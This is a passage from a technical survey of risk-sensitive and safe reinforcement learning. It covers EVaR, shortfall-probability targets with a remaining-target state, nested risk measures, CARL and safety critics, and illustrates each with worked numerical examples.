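$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(X)=\sup_{\beta>0}\Big(\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(X)+\frac{\log\alpha}{\beta}\Big)$$

The agent learns a policy for each of many values of $\beta$ and keeps the policy with the highest score. Su and colleagues recommend EVaR as a close approximation to value at risk and CVaR, but it can be far more pessimistic. For the worst fifth of the gamble's outcomes, CVaR is −4 and EVaR is about −15.7.

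The tests used two small problems, a walk along a cliff and a gambler who may go broke. After about 20,000 samples, the learned EVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ matched the value that an exact method computed from known probabilities on both problems. Six repetitions of the cliff walk with different random seeds gave nearly the same result, with a standard deviation of 0.015.

Su and colleagues also simulated 48,000 runs of the cliff walk with each of two policies, one learned for $\alpha=0.2$ and one for the less cautious $\alpha=0.6$. The cautious policy had a mean return of 1.92, and its return was always positive. The other had a mean of −0.074. EVaR always lies between the worst outcome and the mean, so by these figures the cautious policy's EVaR at $\alpha=0.6$ is positive and the other policy's is negative. The policy learned for $\alpha=0.6$ therefore cannot have been optimal for that level,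 unless the simulation differed from the training problem.

Both the proof and the tests use a table with a separate entry for every state and action. The update could also train a neural network, but Su and colleagues have no guarantee for that case. Discounting causes another problem, because it shrinks later rewards and so weakens the effect of $\beta$ on them. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, the agent treats a gamble ten steps ahead as if $\beta$ were only 0.035. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) presents what it describes as the first Q-learning-style algorithms for exponential utility in discounted problems. It proves that two versions converge with probability 1 and gives a rate of convergence for one of them.

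## Targets for the total reward, from 2016

Often a bad step is acceptable as long as the total reward for the run is high enough. A shop, for example, has to cover its rent by the end of the month, but it doesn't matter on which days it earns the money. In such cases the threshold $\tau$ applies to the return $G$ instead of a single reward, and the agent minimises $P(G<\tau)$, which is Roy's criterion applied to a whole run.

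When the target is for the total reward, whether a step is risky depends on what the agent has already earned. Suppose the target for a run is 10, and two agents are in the same state with one step left. Each can take a sure 2, or a gamble that pays 6 with probability one half and 0 otherwise. The first agent has earned 9 and needs 1 more, so the sure 2 always succeeds and the gamble fails half the time. The second has earned 5 and needs 5 more, so the sure 2 always fails and the gamble succeeds half the time.

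### Adding the remaining target to the state

The usual remedy is to include the reward still needed in the state. Ma and Yu (2016), in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*, credit Bouakiz and Kebir with pointing out in 1995 that an agent with a target needs to know its cumulative reward. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, use the remaining target instead, which gives the same information.

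Let $b$ be the remaining target. It starts at $\tau$, and the agent subtracts each reward from it. At the end of the run, the agent has fallen short if $b$ is still positive. The lowest achievable shortfall probability $F$ therefore equals 1 at the end if $b>0$ and 0 otherwise, and for earlier steps the agent works backwards:

$$F_t(s,b)=\min_a\sum_{s',r}p(s',r\mid s,a)\,F_{t+1}(s',\,b-r)$$

This is an ordinary Bellman equation with a larger state. It works because the shortfall probability before a transition is an average of the possible shortfall probabilities after it. The equation also gives each transition a graded risk label, $F_{t+1}(s',b-r)$, which is the probability of missing the target after that transition if the agent acts optimally from then on.

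For the last step of the example, the equation gives:

| Still needed | Shortfall probability, sure 2 | Shortfall probability, gamble | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0 | 0 | either |
| more than 0, up to 2 | 0 | 0.5 | sure 2 |
| more than 2, up to 6 | 1 | 0.5 | gamble |
| more than 6 | 1 | 1 | either |

Now suppose the agent makes this choice twice. With a target of 4, it should take the sure 2 both times, since it then never falls short. With a target of 5, it should gamble first. Taking the sure 2 first leaves 3 to earn, and the gamble it then needs fails half the time. If it gambles first, a single win reaches the target, so it falls short only when both gambles fail, which happens 25 percent of the time.

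With a discount factor, the remaining target becomes $(b-r)/\gamma$, because later rewards count for less and the agent needs more of them. Corlay and Sibel (2023), in *Minimizing the Outage Probability in a Markov Decision Process*, show how a target changes the behaviour of the can-collecting robot. In their version, waiting earns 0.4, a successful search 0.9 and a rescue −1, a search on a low charge succeeds 80 percent of the time, and $\gamma=0.8$. From a low charge, always searching has the highest expected return, 3.18. Waiting forever yields exactly 2, so it is certain to exceed any lower target and miss any higher one. On a low charge, their algorithm chose to wait when the target was 1.8 and to search when it was 2.2.

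Their algorithm, however, applies the same target in every state, whatever the robot has already earned, and with a target of 2.2 this leads to some avoidable failures. After one successful search from a low charge, the robot needs only (2.2 − 0.9)/0.8 = 1.625 more, which it is certain to get by waiting forever. A robot that took its earnings into account would then stop searching, but the robot that always searches keeps risking rescues and sometimes misses the target.

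The extra state requires more computation. Xia and Pan warn that the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the run. But if the rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a run of 100 steps has only 1,001 possible totals, so rounding the rewards can keep the problem manageable. Corlay and Sibel similarly group returns that are nearly equal.

### Gambling to catch up

An agent with a target takes more risk after bad luck, which is the opposite of what people would want from most machines. For example, a delivery robot would drive faster when it is behind schedule. As under Roy's rule, there is no limit on how much the agent will risk losing.

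Suppose the agent that needs a reward of 5 on its last step has a third option, which gives a reward of 6 with probability 0.6 and −1,000 otherwise. The table compares the three options.

| Option | Shortfall probability | Mean shortfall | Mean squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gamble | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Long shot | 0.4 | 402 | 404,010 |

An agent that minimises shortfall probability takes the long shot. Penalising the size of the shortfall instead stops the agent from preferring a gamble to a sure amount that is at least as large as the gamble's mean. The mean shortfall still favours the gamble here, but for a better reason, since the gamble pays 3 on average and the alternative is a sure 2. With the squared shortfall, the agent takes the sure 2 and misses the target by 3. Both measures use the same extra state as shortfall probability. Without discounting,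 the designer only has to score the end of the run by $\max(0,b)$ or its square, instead of by whether $b$ is positive.

Another reply is to keep the shortfall probability as the objective and limit the mean shortfall. A limit of 3 excludes the long shot, so the agent chooses the gamble. But the agent may fall so far behind that no option meets the limit, and the designer also has to specify what it should do in that case. For example, if the agent needs 7, the mean shortfall is 5 for the sure 2 and 4 for the gamble.

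Once the agent has secured its target, earning more reward does not reduce its shortfall. A designer can break ties by expected return, or maximize expected return subject to a limit on shortfall.

Gambling can still be right for the owners of a company close to bankruptcy, who may care only about the probability of a shortfall. Its creditors may disagree, because they bear any further losses once the company is bankrupt.

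### Why rewards must not be averaged

Many algorithms and textbooks use a reward $r(s,a)$ that depends only on the state and the action. If the actual reward also depends on the next state, they replace it with its average over the next states. Ma and Yu point out that this leaves the expected return unchanged but changes the distribution of the return, and with it the shortfall probability.

For example, when the can-collecting robot searches on low charge, it earns either 2 or −3, with an average of 1.5. An agent given only the average would conclude that the reward for searching can never fall below a threshold of −1, so it would overlook the −3 the robot earns when it has to be rescued.

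Ma and Yu use the example of a shop that can stock two items. Placing an order costs 4 plus 2 per item, and each item sells for 8. Each day, customers want zero, one or two items, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The shop starts empty and trades for two days, after which each leftover item is worth 1. If it orders two items on the first day, it earns −8, 0 or 8, depending on demand. The average is 0, so the reward in the simplified model is 0 in all three cases.

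The table gives the highest probability of reaching two different targets.

| Target for the two days | Actual rewards | Averaged rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0.6875 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |

The averaged model underestimates the shop's chances, and at a target of 9 it is also wrong about how the shop can succeed. It predicts success only if nobody buys anything on the first day, because the shop then has a full shelf and, in the model, has lost nothing. The shop has actually lost 8, so even if it sells both items the next day it ends with 8. This is the one case in which it cannot reach the target. The shop can reach it by selling both items on the first day, or by selling one, reordering and selling two.

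The same example shows why the shop needs to know its remaining target. If it sold one item on the first day, it has earned 0 and has one item left. With a target of 7.5, it should order nothing and hope to sell that item for 8. With a target of 9, one sale isn't enough, so it has to order another item.

The error persists in long runs. Ma and Yu extended a similar problem to 500 days and estimated the distribution of the total reward. For a target of around 1,600, averaging changed the best probability of success by about 0.2.

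An algorithm that tracks the remaining target can avoid the error by subtracting the reward of each actual transition. Xia and Pan write their equations with $r(s,a)$, so a designer whose rewards depend on the next state has to subtract $r(s,a,s')$ instead. For methods that require rewards to depend only on the state, Ma and Yu turn each transition into a state. If the shop goes from two items to one, the new state is the pair (2, 1), and its reward is what the shop earned on that transition. Every run keeps its probability and its rewards, so the distribution of the return is unchanged.

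Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to rewards that are random even when the next state is known, and to policies that choose actions at random. They tested the original transformation on an endless version of the shop with storage costs and $\gamma=0.95$. For one fixed ordering policy, they estimated the distribution of the return from its mean and variance, then compared the estimated and simulated probabilities that the return stays below each level. The largest gap was 0.145 with averaged rewards and 0.012 with the transformation.

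Averaging rewards makes the variance too small because it removes the variation between transitions that start from the same state. An agent that relies on averaged rewards will therefore tend to underestimate how much its returns vary. The transformation requires more memory because three stock levels become nine pairs, and in the general version the new state also contains the action and the reward.

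### Expected return with a limit on bad runs

Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, make the expected return the objective and shortfall the constraint:

$$\max_\pi E[G]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(G\le R_{min})\le\epsilon$$

The designer sets the lowest acceptable return, $R_{min}$, and the highest acceptable probability of ending at or below it, $\epsilon$. Once that probability is within the limit, the agent still benefits from raising its average return, but not from lowering it to make a shortfall even less likely.

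Their algorithm does not solve this problem directly. It uses distributional reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the whole distribution of the future return $Z(s,a)$ for each action instead of only its mean. The agent then chooses the action with the highest score

$$U(s,a)=\alpha\,E[Z(s,a)]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{VaR}_\rho[Z(s,a)]$$

In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and $\rho$ was 10 percent, so the score was halfway between the mean return and the level that the return falls below one time in ten. Using this score takes only a small change to an existing algorithm, and a person can inspect the learned distributions to see why the agent prefers one action to another.

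Théate and Ernst tested it in three small worlds of three by three cells, which they designed so that the best average and the lowest risk require different routes:

- In *risky rewards*, two goals are equally far away. One pays 0.3 on average. The other pays about 1 three times out of four and about −1 otherwise. Each step on the way costs about 0.1.
- In *risky transitions*, both goals pay about 1 and each step on the way costs about 0.3. The nearer goal lies against a wind that pushes the agent back half the time, while the route to the other goal is longer but safer.
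- In *risky grid world*, the direct route to a goal worth about 1 crosses a trap that costs about 2 one time in four. The detours are longer, and a wind blows a quarter of the time.

The table compares their agent with an ordinary deep Q-network. The figures are for the total reward of a run without discounting.

| World | Mean, ordinary | Mean, risk-sensitive | 10 percent level, ordinary | 10 percent level, risk-sensitive |
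|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky rewards | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.25 | −0.13 |
| Risky transitions | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Risky grid world | 0.35 | 0.33 | −1.03 | 0.02 |

Avoiding the trap reduced the agent's mean reward by two thirds in the first world but by almost nothing in the last.

Whether these choices are right depends on $R_{min}$ and $\epsilon$, which the score does not include. Suppose a designer will accept a total reward of 0 or less at most 10 percent of the time. In *risky transitions*, the ordinary agent already meets this limit, because its 10 percent level is above 0. It also has the higher mean, so its route is better under the constrained objective, even though the safer route has the better score.

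In *risky rewards*, the published reward distributions imply that the safe route ends at or below 0 about 28 percent of the time, because its reward averages 0.1 and small random variations can push it below zero. The risky route does so only 25 percent of the time. With $R_{min}$ at −0.5, the safe route almost never falls short, while the risky one still does 25 percent of the time.

The score also covers only future rewards, so the agent can't account for what it has already earned towards the minimum. Théate and Ernst acknowledge that maximising the score is not equivalent to their original objective. They don't prove that the algorithm converges. They suggest that a later version could reject actions that are too risky.

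### Raising value at risk with a series of targets

For a given probability $\alpha$, Xia and Pan find the policy with the highest value at risk by solving a series of problems with fixed targets. They rely on a simple relationship between the two measures:

$$P(G\le\lambda)<\alpha\quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G)>\lambda$$

The algorithm starts with any policy and calculates its value at risk $\lambda$. It then uses the remaining target to find the policy with the lowest probability of a total reward at or below $\lambda$. If that probability is less than $\alpha$, the new policy has a higher value at risk, and the algorithm repeats these steps with it. Otherwise, no policy has a higher value at risk, and the algorithm stops.

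Take the choice between a sure 2 and the gamble, made twice, with $\alpha=0.3$:

1. Always taking the sure 2 gives a total of 4, so the value at risk is 4.
2. To exceed 4, the agent should gamble, and gamble again if it loses. This fails with probability 0.25, which is less than 0.3. If the agent takes the sure 2 after a win, its total is 8 half the time, 6 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The value at risk is now 6.
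3. To exceed 6, the agent has to win at least one gamble and take the sure 2 on the other step, or win both gambles. No policy fails less than half the time, so the algorithm stops at 6.

With $\alpha=0.2$ it would have stopped after the first comparison, because 0.25 exceeds 0.2, and the agent would take the sure 2 both times. With $\alpha=0.3$ the agent again gambles when it is behind and plays safe when it is ahead, and a quarter of its runs end with nothing.

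Xia and Pan prove that the algorithm finds an optimal policy after a finite number of rounds, and that this policy is deterministic but depends on past rewards. The algorithm requires the transition probabilities, unlike the Q-learning method for quantiles from 2024. Each round also evaluates the current policy at every possible total, so the larger state still adds computation.

They also study the value at risk of a single reward in a process that runs indefinitely. Here the agent needs no extra state. It gives each step a penalty of 1 if the reward is at or below $\lambda$ and 0 otherwise, and minimises the average penalty with a standard algorithm. This average is the long-run share of these penalised steps, which Gosavi and Parulekar also penalise.

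### When the best plan changes halfway

As Delage points out, an agent that optimises a measure of the total return, such as value at risk or CVaR, may want to change its plan halfway through. In *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell, Gupta and Shao (2024) call a risk measure time-inconsistent if it rates one prospect as less risky than another and later reverses the order, given more information.

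Suppose a run ends immediately with a total of 0 half the time. Otherwise the agent reaches the choice between the sure 2 and the gamble. It evaluates both by CVaR over the worst 80 percent of outcomes:

| Time of evaluation | Sure 2 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| On reaching the choice | 2 | 2.25 |

At the start, the agent plans to take the sure 2. When it reaches the choice, it prefers the gamble, although it has learned only that the run did not end early, which it knew could happen. At the start, early endings make up most of the worst 80 percent of outcomes, so the measure leaves out most of the gamble's wins. Once the agent reaches the choice, early endings are no longer possible, and the measure counts more of the wins.

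With CVaR or value at risk, a plan may be best as seen from the start but later require an action that looks wrong by the agent's own measure. The designer can make the agent stick to the original plan anyway, which Haskell and colleagues describe as a pre-committed policy. A fixed target doesn't cause this problem if the agent tracks how much more reward it needs to reach the target.

### Nested risk measures

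The alternative is to build the measure out of single steps. The agent first computes the risk value of its last step, then treats this value as part of the outcome of the step before, and so on back to the start. In terms of rewards,

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\ \sigma\big(r(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s')\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a risk measure, such as CVaR, over the possible next states. With $\sigma$ as the mean, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, cite a proof that a time-consistent measure must have this nested form if it satisfies a few basic conditions. If the result depends only on the present state, it is a Markov risk measure, and the agent doesn't need to remember its earnings or a remaining target.

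In the example, the nested agent values the later choice at 2.25 and plans from the start to gamble at that choice. It will still choose to gamble when it gets there.

Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, define the cost on the full transition, so their version avoids the error that Ma and Yu found. One of their examples is the mean–semideviation measure. For rewards it is

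$$\sigma(X)=E[X]-\kappa\,E\big[\max(0,\,E[X]-X)\big]$$

with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The second term is a mean shortfall whose threshold is the mean of the same distribution. Every transition then has its own gap, the amount by which its reward plus the value of the next state lies below the average for that action.

For the can-collecting robot from the first section, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\kappa=1$, the best policy is still to search on either charge. Its values are 13.2 on a high charge and 12.2 on a low one, and the gaps are:

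| Transition | Reward plus discounted next value | Gap below the action's average |
|---|---|---|
| Search on high, charge stays high | 13.9 | 0 |
| Search on high, charge drops to low | 13.0 | 0.45 |
| Search on low, cans found | 13.0 | 0 |
| Search on low, rescue | 8.9 | 3.7 |

The gap is largest for the rescue. It also picks out the drop in charge without the designer setting a threshold, as the surprise in utility-based Q-learning does.

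### What a nested value means

In the example with the early ending, the nested value is 0.84, but the CVaR of the total reward under the same policy is 0.375. The nested value therefore makes the policy look safer than the original measure does.

The difference can also go the other way, and it can be infinite. In the earlier task, where each step gives a reward of −1 and the run then ends with probability 0.1, the average total over the worst 90 percent of runs is −11. The nested version averages over the worst 90 percent of outcomes at every step. The run continues in all of these, so the nested value is minus infinity. With the worst 95 percent at every step, the nested value is −19. Çavuş and Ruszczyński therefore derive conditions under which a nested risk stays finite when a task has no fixed length. They apply the theory to the timing of an organ transplant, which earlier work had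 studied assuming a risk-neutral patient.

Haskell and colleagues cite earlier research objecting that nested measures are hard to elicit, interpret and justify, and that they can be too conservative. Eliciting one means asking the decision maker for a suitable one-step measure in every state and period. A plant manager can say how much cash the plant must have by December, but she would struggle to say how averse she is to uncertainty about a single day's income and future value combined.

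They propose starting from such targets instead. The decision maker says which payoff streams are acceptable, and the risk of a plan is the lowest cost of making its payoffs acceptable. For the plant manager, this cost might be the starting capital she needs to meet her cash-flow targets. The framework includes nested measures, expected utility and CVaR as special cases. Risk defined this way is easier to interpret than a nested measure, but the agent may again need extra information in its state, such as its accumulated wealth, which nested measures don't require.

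### Learning nested risk from small batches

Small samples give biased estimates of most risk measures, a problem that Wang and Delage solved with multi-level Monte Carlo. Ruszczyński and Zhang instead choose measures that are easy to estimate. From the same state and action, the agent draws a small batch of $N$ next states and takes the worst value among them. The measure is the average of this worst value over all possible batches, so each batch gives an unbiased estimate. The batch does not have to grow during learning, and $N=2$ is enough to make the agent risk-averse.

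Two draws of the gamble both win with probability 0.25, so the worse draw averages 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. The designer can take a weighted average of this and the gamble's mean of 3. If the worse draw has weight $\kappa$, the gamble is worth $3-1.5\kappa$, and the agent prefers the sure 2 once $\kappa$ exceeds two thirds.

To handle large problems, Ruszczyński and Zhang describe each state-action pair by $d$ features and assume that the pair's risk is a weighted mixture of $d$ unknown basic risk measures, with the features as weights. The agent can then estimate the risk of pairs it has never tried. If a dangerous action has features similar to those of safe ones, however, its risk estimate will be too low.

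They prove a bound on the regret, the total amount by which the agent's policies are worse than the best one over $K$ training runs. With high probability, and apart from logarithmic factors, it grows no faster than

$$d^{3/2}\,H\,N^{H-1}\sqrt{K}$$

where $H$ is the number of stages in a run. Because of the square root, the average regret per run shrinks as training continues. But the factor $N^{H-1}$ grows quickly with the length of the run. At $N=2$ it is 16 for five stages and about 524,000 for twenty. Each additional stage doubles it, so the agent needs roughly four times as many training runs for the same guarantee on its average regret.

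The bound is a worst case, so the method may learn faster in practice. Ruszczyński and Zhang demonstrate the method on an assignment problem with a known solution and on a choice between several uncertain options over a short horizon. Like Wang and Delage's first algorithm, it needs a simulator, because it must draw several next states from the same starting point.

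## Choosing the criterion and its threshold for a given problem

No criterion suits every task, so researchers have tried to work out which problems each one fits. In 2015 safe reinforcement learning still had no established classification, and García and Fernández proposed one. They separate methods that change what the agent maximises from methods that keep the usual objective and change how the agent explores. The first group has four classes:

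| Class | What the agent aims for | Where it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | the best worst return | avoiding risk is imperative | counts severe events that may never happen |
| Risk-sensitive | a return adjusted for risk | a firm would give up some profit to avoid bankruptcy | the adjusted values hide the true long-term return |
| Constrained | the highest expected return within a limit | a reasonably good policy already exists | somebody has to choose the limit |
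| Other | a financial measure such as value at risk | decisions that need a low risk of huge costs | can lead to extreme caution |

The constrained class is the most varied. A designer who wants to improve an existing policy can require the expected return to stay above a set level throughout. Other constraints cap the variance of the return or require that the agent can always get back to where it started with a set probability, which a crashed helicopter cannot do. New York State's tax department used a learning system for tax collection with constraints from the law, business rules and available resources.

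García and Fernández see three weaknesses in constraints. Designers can easily make the limit too loose or too strict, the limit does not prevent fatal consequences in the short term, and the return and its variance describe the danger poorly in most risky tasks. The last objection does not apply to Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which limits the probability of reaching an error state to $\omega$. But García and Fernández class that method as risk-sensitive because its algorithm maximises a weighted sum. They classify methods by formula, so a designer who knows only the problem cannot use the classes to choose a method.

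A measure from the right field can still work poorly. The survey describes an experiment by Castro and colleagues in which agents divided money between liquid assets and one that was hard to sell and might default. The agent that maximised the Sharpe ratio almost never bought the risky asset, and Castro and colleagues suggested trying other measures.

The choice of objective also cannot protect an agent that starts with no knowledge and explores at random. García and Fernández conclude that avoiding accidents completely in a high-risk environment requires outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or advice from a teacher.

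### The dangers that researchers study

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues started from the problems instead of the formulas. Their search found 418 papers, and they analysed the 72 that dealt with risk, proposed or extended a method, and tested it.

They describe every danger as a set of transitions. Besides domain and policy risks, they define exploration risks, which consist of transitions that meet two conditions:

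$$K(s,a)<k\quad\text{and}\quad r+V(s')<u$$

Here $K(s,a)$ is the agent's confidence, between 0 and 1, that it understands what action $a$ does in state $s$, and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. The designer sets $k$ and $u$.

The second condition sets a threshold on the reward plus the value of the next state, so it can catch a transition whose harm comes later. For the can-collecting robot, the state values are 16.5 on a high charge and 15.7 on a low one. A rescue therefore scores −3 + 16.5 = 13.5, and a successful search on a low charge scores 2 + 15.7 = 17.7. With $u=15$, the rescue is the only undesirable transition. Once the robot has searched often enough for its confidence to reach $k$, the rescue stops being an exploration risk, but it remains a domain risk because the search could have gone better.

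The study gives each danger seven attributes. Two of them are whether chance plays a part and whether the harm comes later. The table shows how the 178 dangers divide on the other five.

| Attribute | Number of dangers |
|---|---|
| Source | environment 151, another agent or person 16, the agent itself 11 |
| Target | the agent 148, environment 20, another agent or person 10 |
| Severity in real life | none 67, low 29, medium 45, high 15, fatal 22 |
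| Can the agent still reach its goal? | without loss 57, with some loss 74, no 47 |
| Probability when the agent takes the action | certain 112, 50% or more 15, 25–50% 3, 10–25% 9, 1–10% 4, below 1% none, unknown 35 |

These experiments give a designer limited guidance because they include few rare dangers, and criteria differ most on rare, severe losses. In the earlier comparison of three actions, the action with a 1 percent chance of losing 100 was the safest by shortfall probability and the most dangerous by worst case. The last row shows that only 4 of the 143 dangers with a known frequency had a probability below 10 percent. A method may therefore have done well without being tested on the events where its criterion differs most from the others. The row for targets shows another gap, since only 10 dangers mainly affected another agent or person.

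Different fields also study different dangers. In the next table, a hazard state is one the agent should avoid but can survive, a death state ends the task, and a random transition is an action with an unintended or uncertain result.

| Field | Hazard state | Death state | Random transition | Constraint | Cost of an action | Specific to one application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 15 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
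| Economics | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer science | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Toy problems | 18 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 11 | 0 |

Engineers mostly name the states or limits that matter, while economists mostly study uncertain results, and their methods differ in a similar way. Constrained criteria were the most common approach, with 18 papers. Ten papers applied them to engineering problems and none to economic ones.

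None of the 72 papers used a worst-case criterion, but researchers may not have abandoned it. The search terms included "safe", "risk-sensitive" and "risk management" but not "robust", the usual word for guarding against the worst environment, so the search could have missed relevant papers. A method's popularity in a field also does not show that it works best there, and 58 of the papers tested their method in only one field.

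### Low rewards or named catastrophes

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduces CARL, an agent that can use either reward-based or event-based labels on the same task, so the two can be compared. CARL first trains in simulated environments that differ in one respect, such as the width of a car, and where accidents do no real harm. It must then adapt to a new environment, usually outside the training range, where an accident ends the run.

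CARL trains several neural networks to predict the effects of its actions. Their disagreement shows where the agent lacks experience. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures for each candidate plan and scores the plan in one of two ways:

- The reward version takes the average total reward over the worst half of the simulated futures, which is a CVaR.
- The state version takes the average over all futures and subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophes. It needs somebody to label catastrophic states during practice.

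The penalty is $\lambda\,g(A)$, where $A$ is the plan. At each step of the plan, the agent computes the share of networks whose predicted probability of a catastrophe is above a cut-off $\beta$, normally 0.5, and $g(A)$ is the sum of these shares.

Suppose a slow plan earns 6 in every future, and a fast plan earns 10 in half of them and 4 in the rest. The reward version chooses the slow plan, because the worst half of the fast plan's futures averages 4. The state version chooses the fast plan, which averages 7, unless the networks predict a catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ so high that a single warning from one network at one step lowers a plan's score by at least 10,000 points. In practice, the agent looks for the plans with the fewest warnings and uses the reward to choose among them.

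They tested both versions on four tasks:

| Task | Catastrophe | Range in practice | Hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | the pole falls or the cart leaves the rail | pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Run with a two-legged robot (half-cheetah) | the head touches the ground | one joint disabled, different each time | front foot disabled |
| Turn a corner in a car | the car touches the edge of the road | car width 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.20 |
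| Rotate two balls in a robotic hand | a ball drops | ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.029 |

The measured difference was largest for the half-cheetah. After ten attempts, the state version's best reward averaged about 1,400 over ten training runs, while the reward version's averaged 750. An agent with the same kind of prediction networks but no caution reached nearly 1,200, so caution about low rewards was worse than no caution. In the car task, only the state version completed the turn with the widest car. In the hand task, it dropped the balls less often than the agent without caution at every size, while the reward version did worst of the three.

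With the longest pole, the two versions did about equally well. Both had accidents in nearly every attempt but kept the pole up longer than the other methods.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the half-cheetah needs state labels to avoid hitting its head, possibly because slow running also produces a low reward, so the worst half of the futures doesn't reliably involve a fall. But the two versions also differ in how they use their labels. The reward version averages over a bad tail, while the state version imposes a huge penalty and has extra information from practice. The experiment therefore supports using catastrophe labels, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the labels themselves.

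The best cut-off $\beta$ depends on how far the new environment differs from the practice environments, which the designer may not know in advance. With the car, a strict cut-off of 0.25 often kept the agent from turning, and sometimes the agent then hit other road edges it had not met during practice. A lenient cut-off of 0.75 led to the most collisions with wide cars but gave the best results at familiar widths.

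### Finding a failure limit

A limit on the predicted probability of failure is easier to interpret than CARL's cut-off, but its value still needs tuning. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a later failure. For a state that is not itself unsafe, it learns

$$Q_{safe}(s,a)=\gamma_{safe}\,E\big[Q_{safe}(s',a')\big]$$

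and an unsafe state has a value of 1. The agent may take an action only if its estimate is at or below a limit $\epsilon$. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

The limit $\epsilon$ changes the agent's route in a simple navigation task called the drunk spider. A narrow bridge leads straight to the goal between two pits of lava, and random noise disturbs the agent's movements. The agent took the long way round both pits when $\epsilon=0.05$ and went between them when $\epsilon=0.2$. It behaved the same way across several trials, but the experiment used only two limits, so it does not show where the agent switches routes.

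A designer has to choose the discount factor and the limit together, because discounting lowers the estimate for harm that is several steps away. A limit of 0.05 therefore does not mean that the agent falls in at most 5 percent of runs. For the spider, Srinivasan and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.65, so a fall that is certain to happen seven steps later has an estimate of $0.65^7$, or 0.049, which is within the limit. With their default discount factor of 0.7 and limit of 0.1, the BurnSim turbine would pass the test eight steps before its unavoidable fatal step, because $0.7^8$ is 0.058. If harm can become unavoidable long before it happens, the discount factor has to be close to 1.

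Srinivasan and colleagues tune both settings during practice, where failures are acceptable, because trying different limits on the real task would cause accidents. During practice, the agent also picks actions with estimates just below the limit, which gives the critic more data near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

The agent then learns a harder task with the limit in place. The spider fell in about 1 percent of its attempts. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5 percent of the time while learning to walk at 0.4, and about three times as often without a critic. In a third task, a robotic hand had to turn a cube further than it had in practice. It dropped the cube least often with the critic, but an agent without one turned the cube more successfully.

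The proof that the discounted probability of failure stays within the limit while the agent learns the new task assumes that the critic is exact, that its practice data covers everything the agent will meet, that a safe action always exists, and that any action that can cause an immediate failure does so with a probability above $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.05$, the proof therefore doesn't cover tasks where an action has a 3 percent chance of causing immediate failure, even though the limit is meant to decide whether such actions are acceptable. The experiments do not rely on these assumptions. For a real task, it is therefore safer to try several limits in practice and choose one by the failure rate it produces than to assume that the failure rate will stay within the chosen limit.

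### Questions for the designer

Before choosing a criterion, a designer has to find out what can go wrong. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest eleven questions for this, including what the agent must avoid at all costs, whether avoiding it matters more than reaching the goal, who else acts in the environment, and whether the sensors are precise. They say they do not yet have a sound method for the whole process.

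Five more questions help turn the list of dangers into a criterion. The examples are the gas turbine, a delivery robot in a hospital corridor, and an agent that invests a family's savings for ten years.

The choice of criterion depends partly on whether the reward already expresses the danger. It does for the savings, because the reward is money and the danger is losing it. The hospital robot is rewarded for deliveries, so a day when it hits a patient could still count as good unless someone labels collisions separately. The turbine's reward expresses the danger only partly, because extra power can offset dangerous humming, so a limit on the humming is the better label.

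**Does the size of a loss matter?** If the family needs $100,000, a shortfall of $1,000 is an inconvenience, but a shortfall of $60,000 may change their plans for good. The mean shortfall therefore suits the family better than the shortfall probability. For the turbine, the probability is enough if any humming above the limit means a breakdown. The robot needs more than one label, because brushing against a sleeve is much less serious than knocking somebody over. The mapping study's severity scale, which runs from minor inconvenience to death, could be a starting point, with stricter limits for more severe levels.

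A worst-case rule is practical only if the agent can avoid the worst case and still do its job. The turbine can do this by holding the fuel at 0.5, with a moderate loss of about 14 percent of the best possible average reward. The robot can rule out driving into somebody only by standing still. An investor can rule out a large loss only by avoiding nearly all risky assets, which may make it impossible to reach $100,000. For the robot and the investor, the designer therefore has to accept some probability of harm.

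The choice of criterion depends partly on whether the agent can observe accidents in training. An investment agent can train on past prices without losing real money, but it will see few severe losses. Ten years of data contain 120 monthly results, so the worst 1 percent is about one month. A robot that works with patients can practise on simulated people or dummies, but these may not move like real patients. A turbine operator may have no records of breakdowns and no accurate simulator. In that case, methods that learn from accidents are unsuitable, and the agent needs a backup controller or prior knowledge of the turbine.

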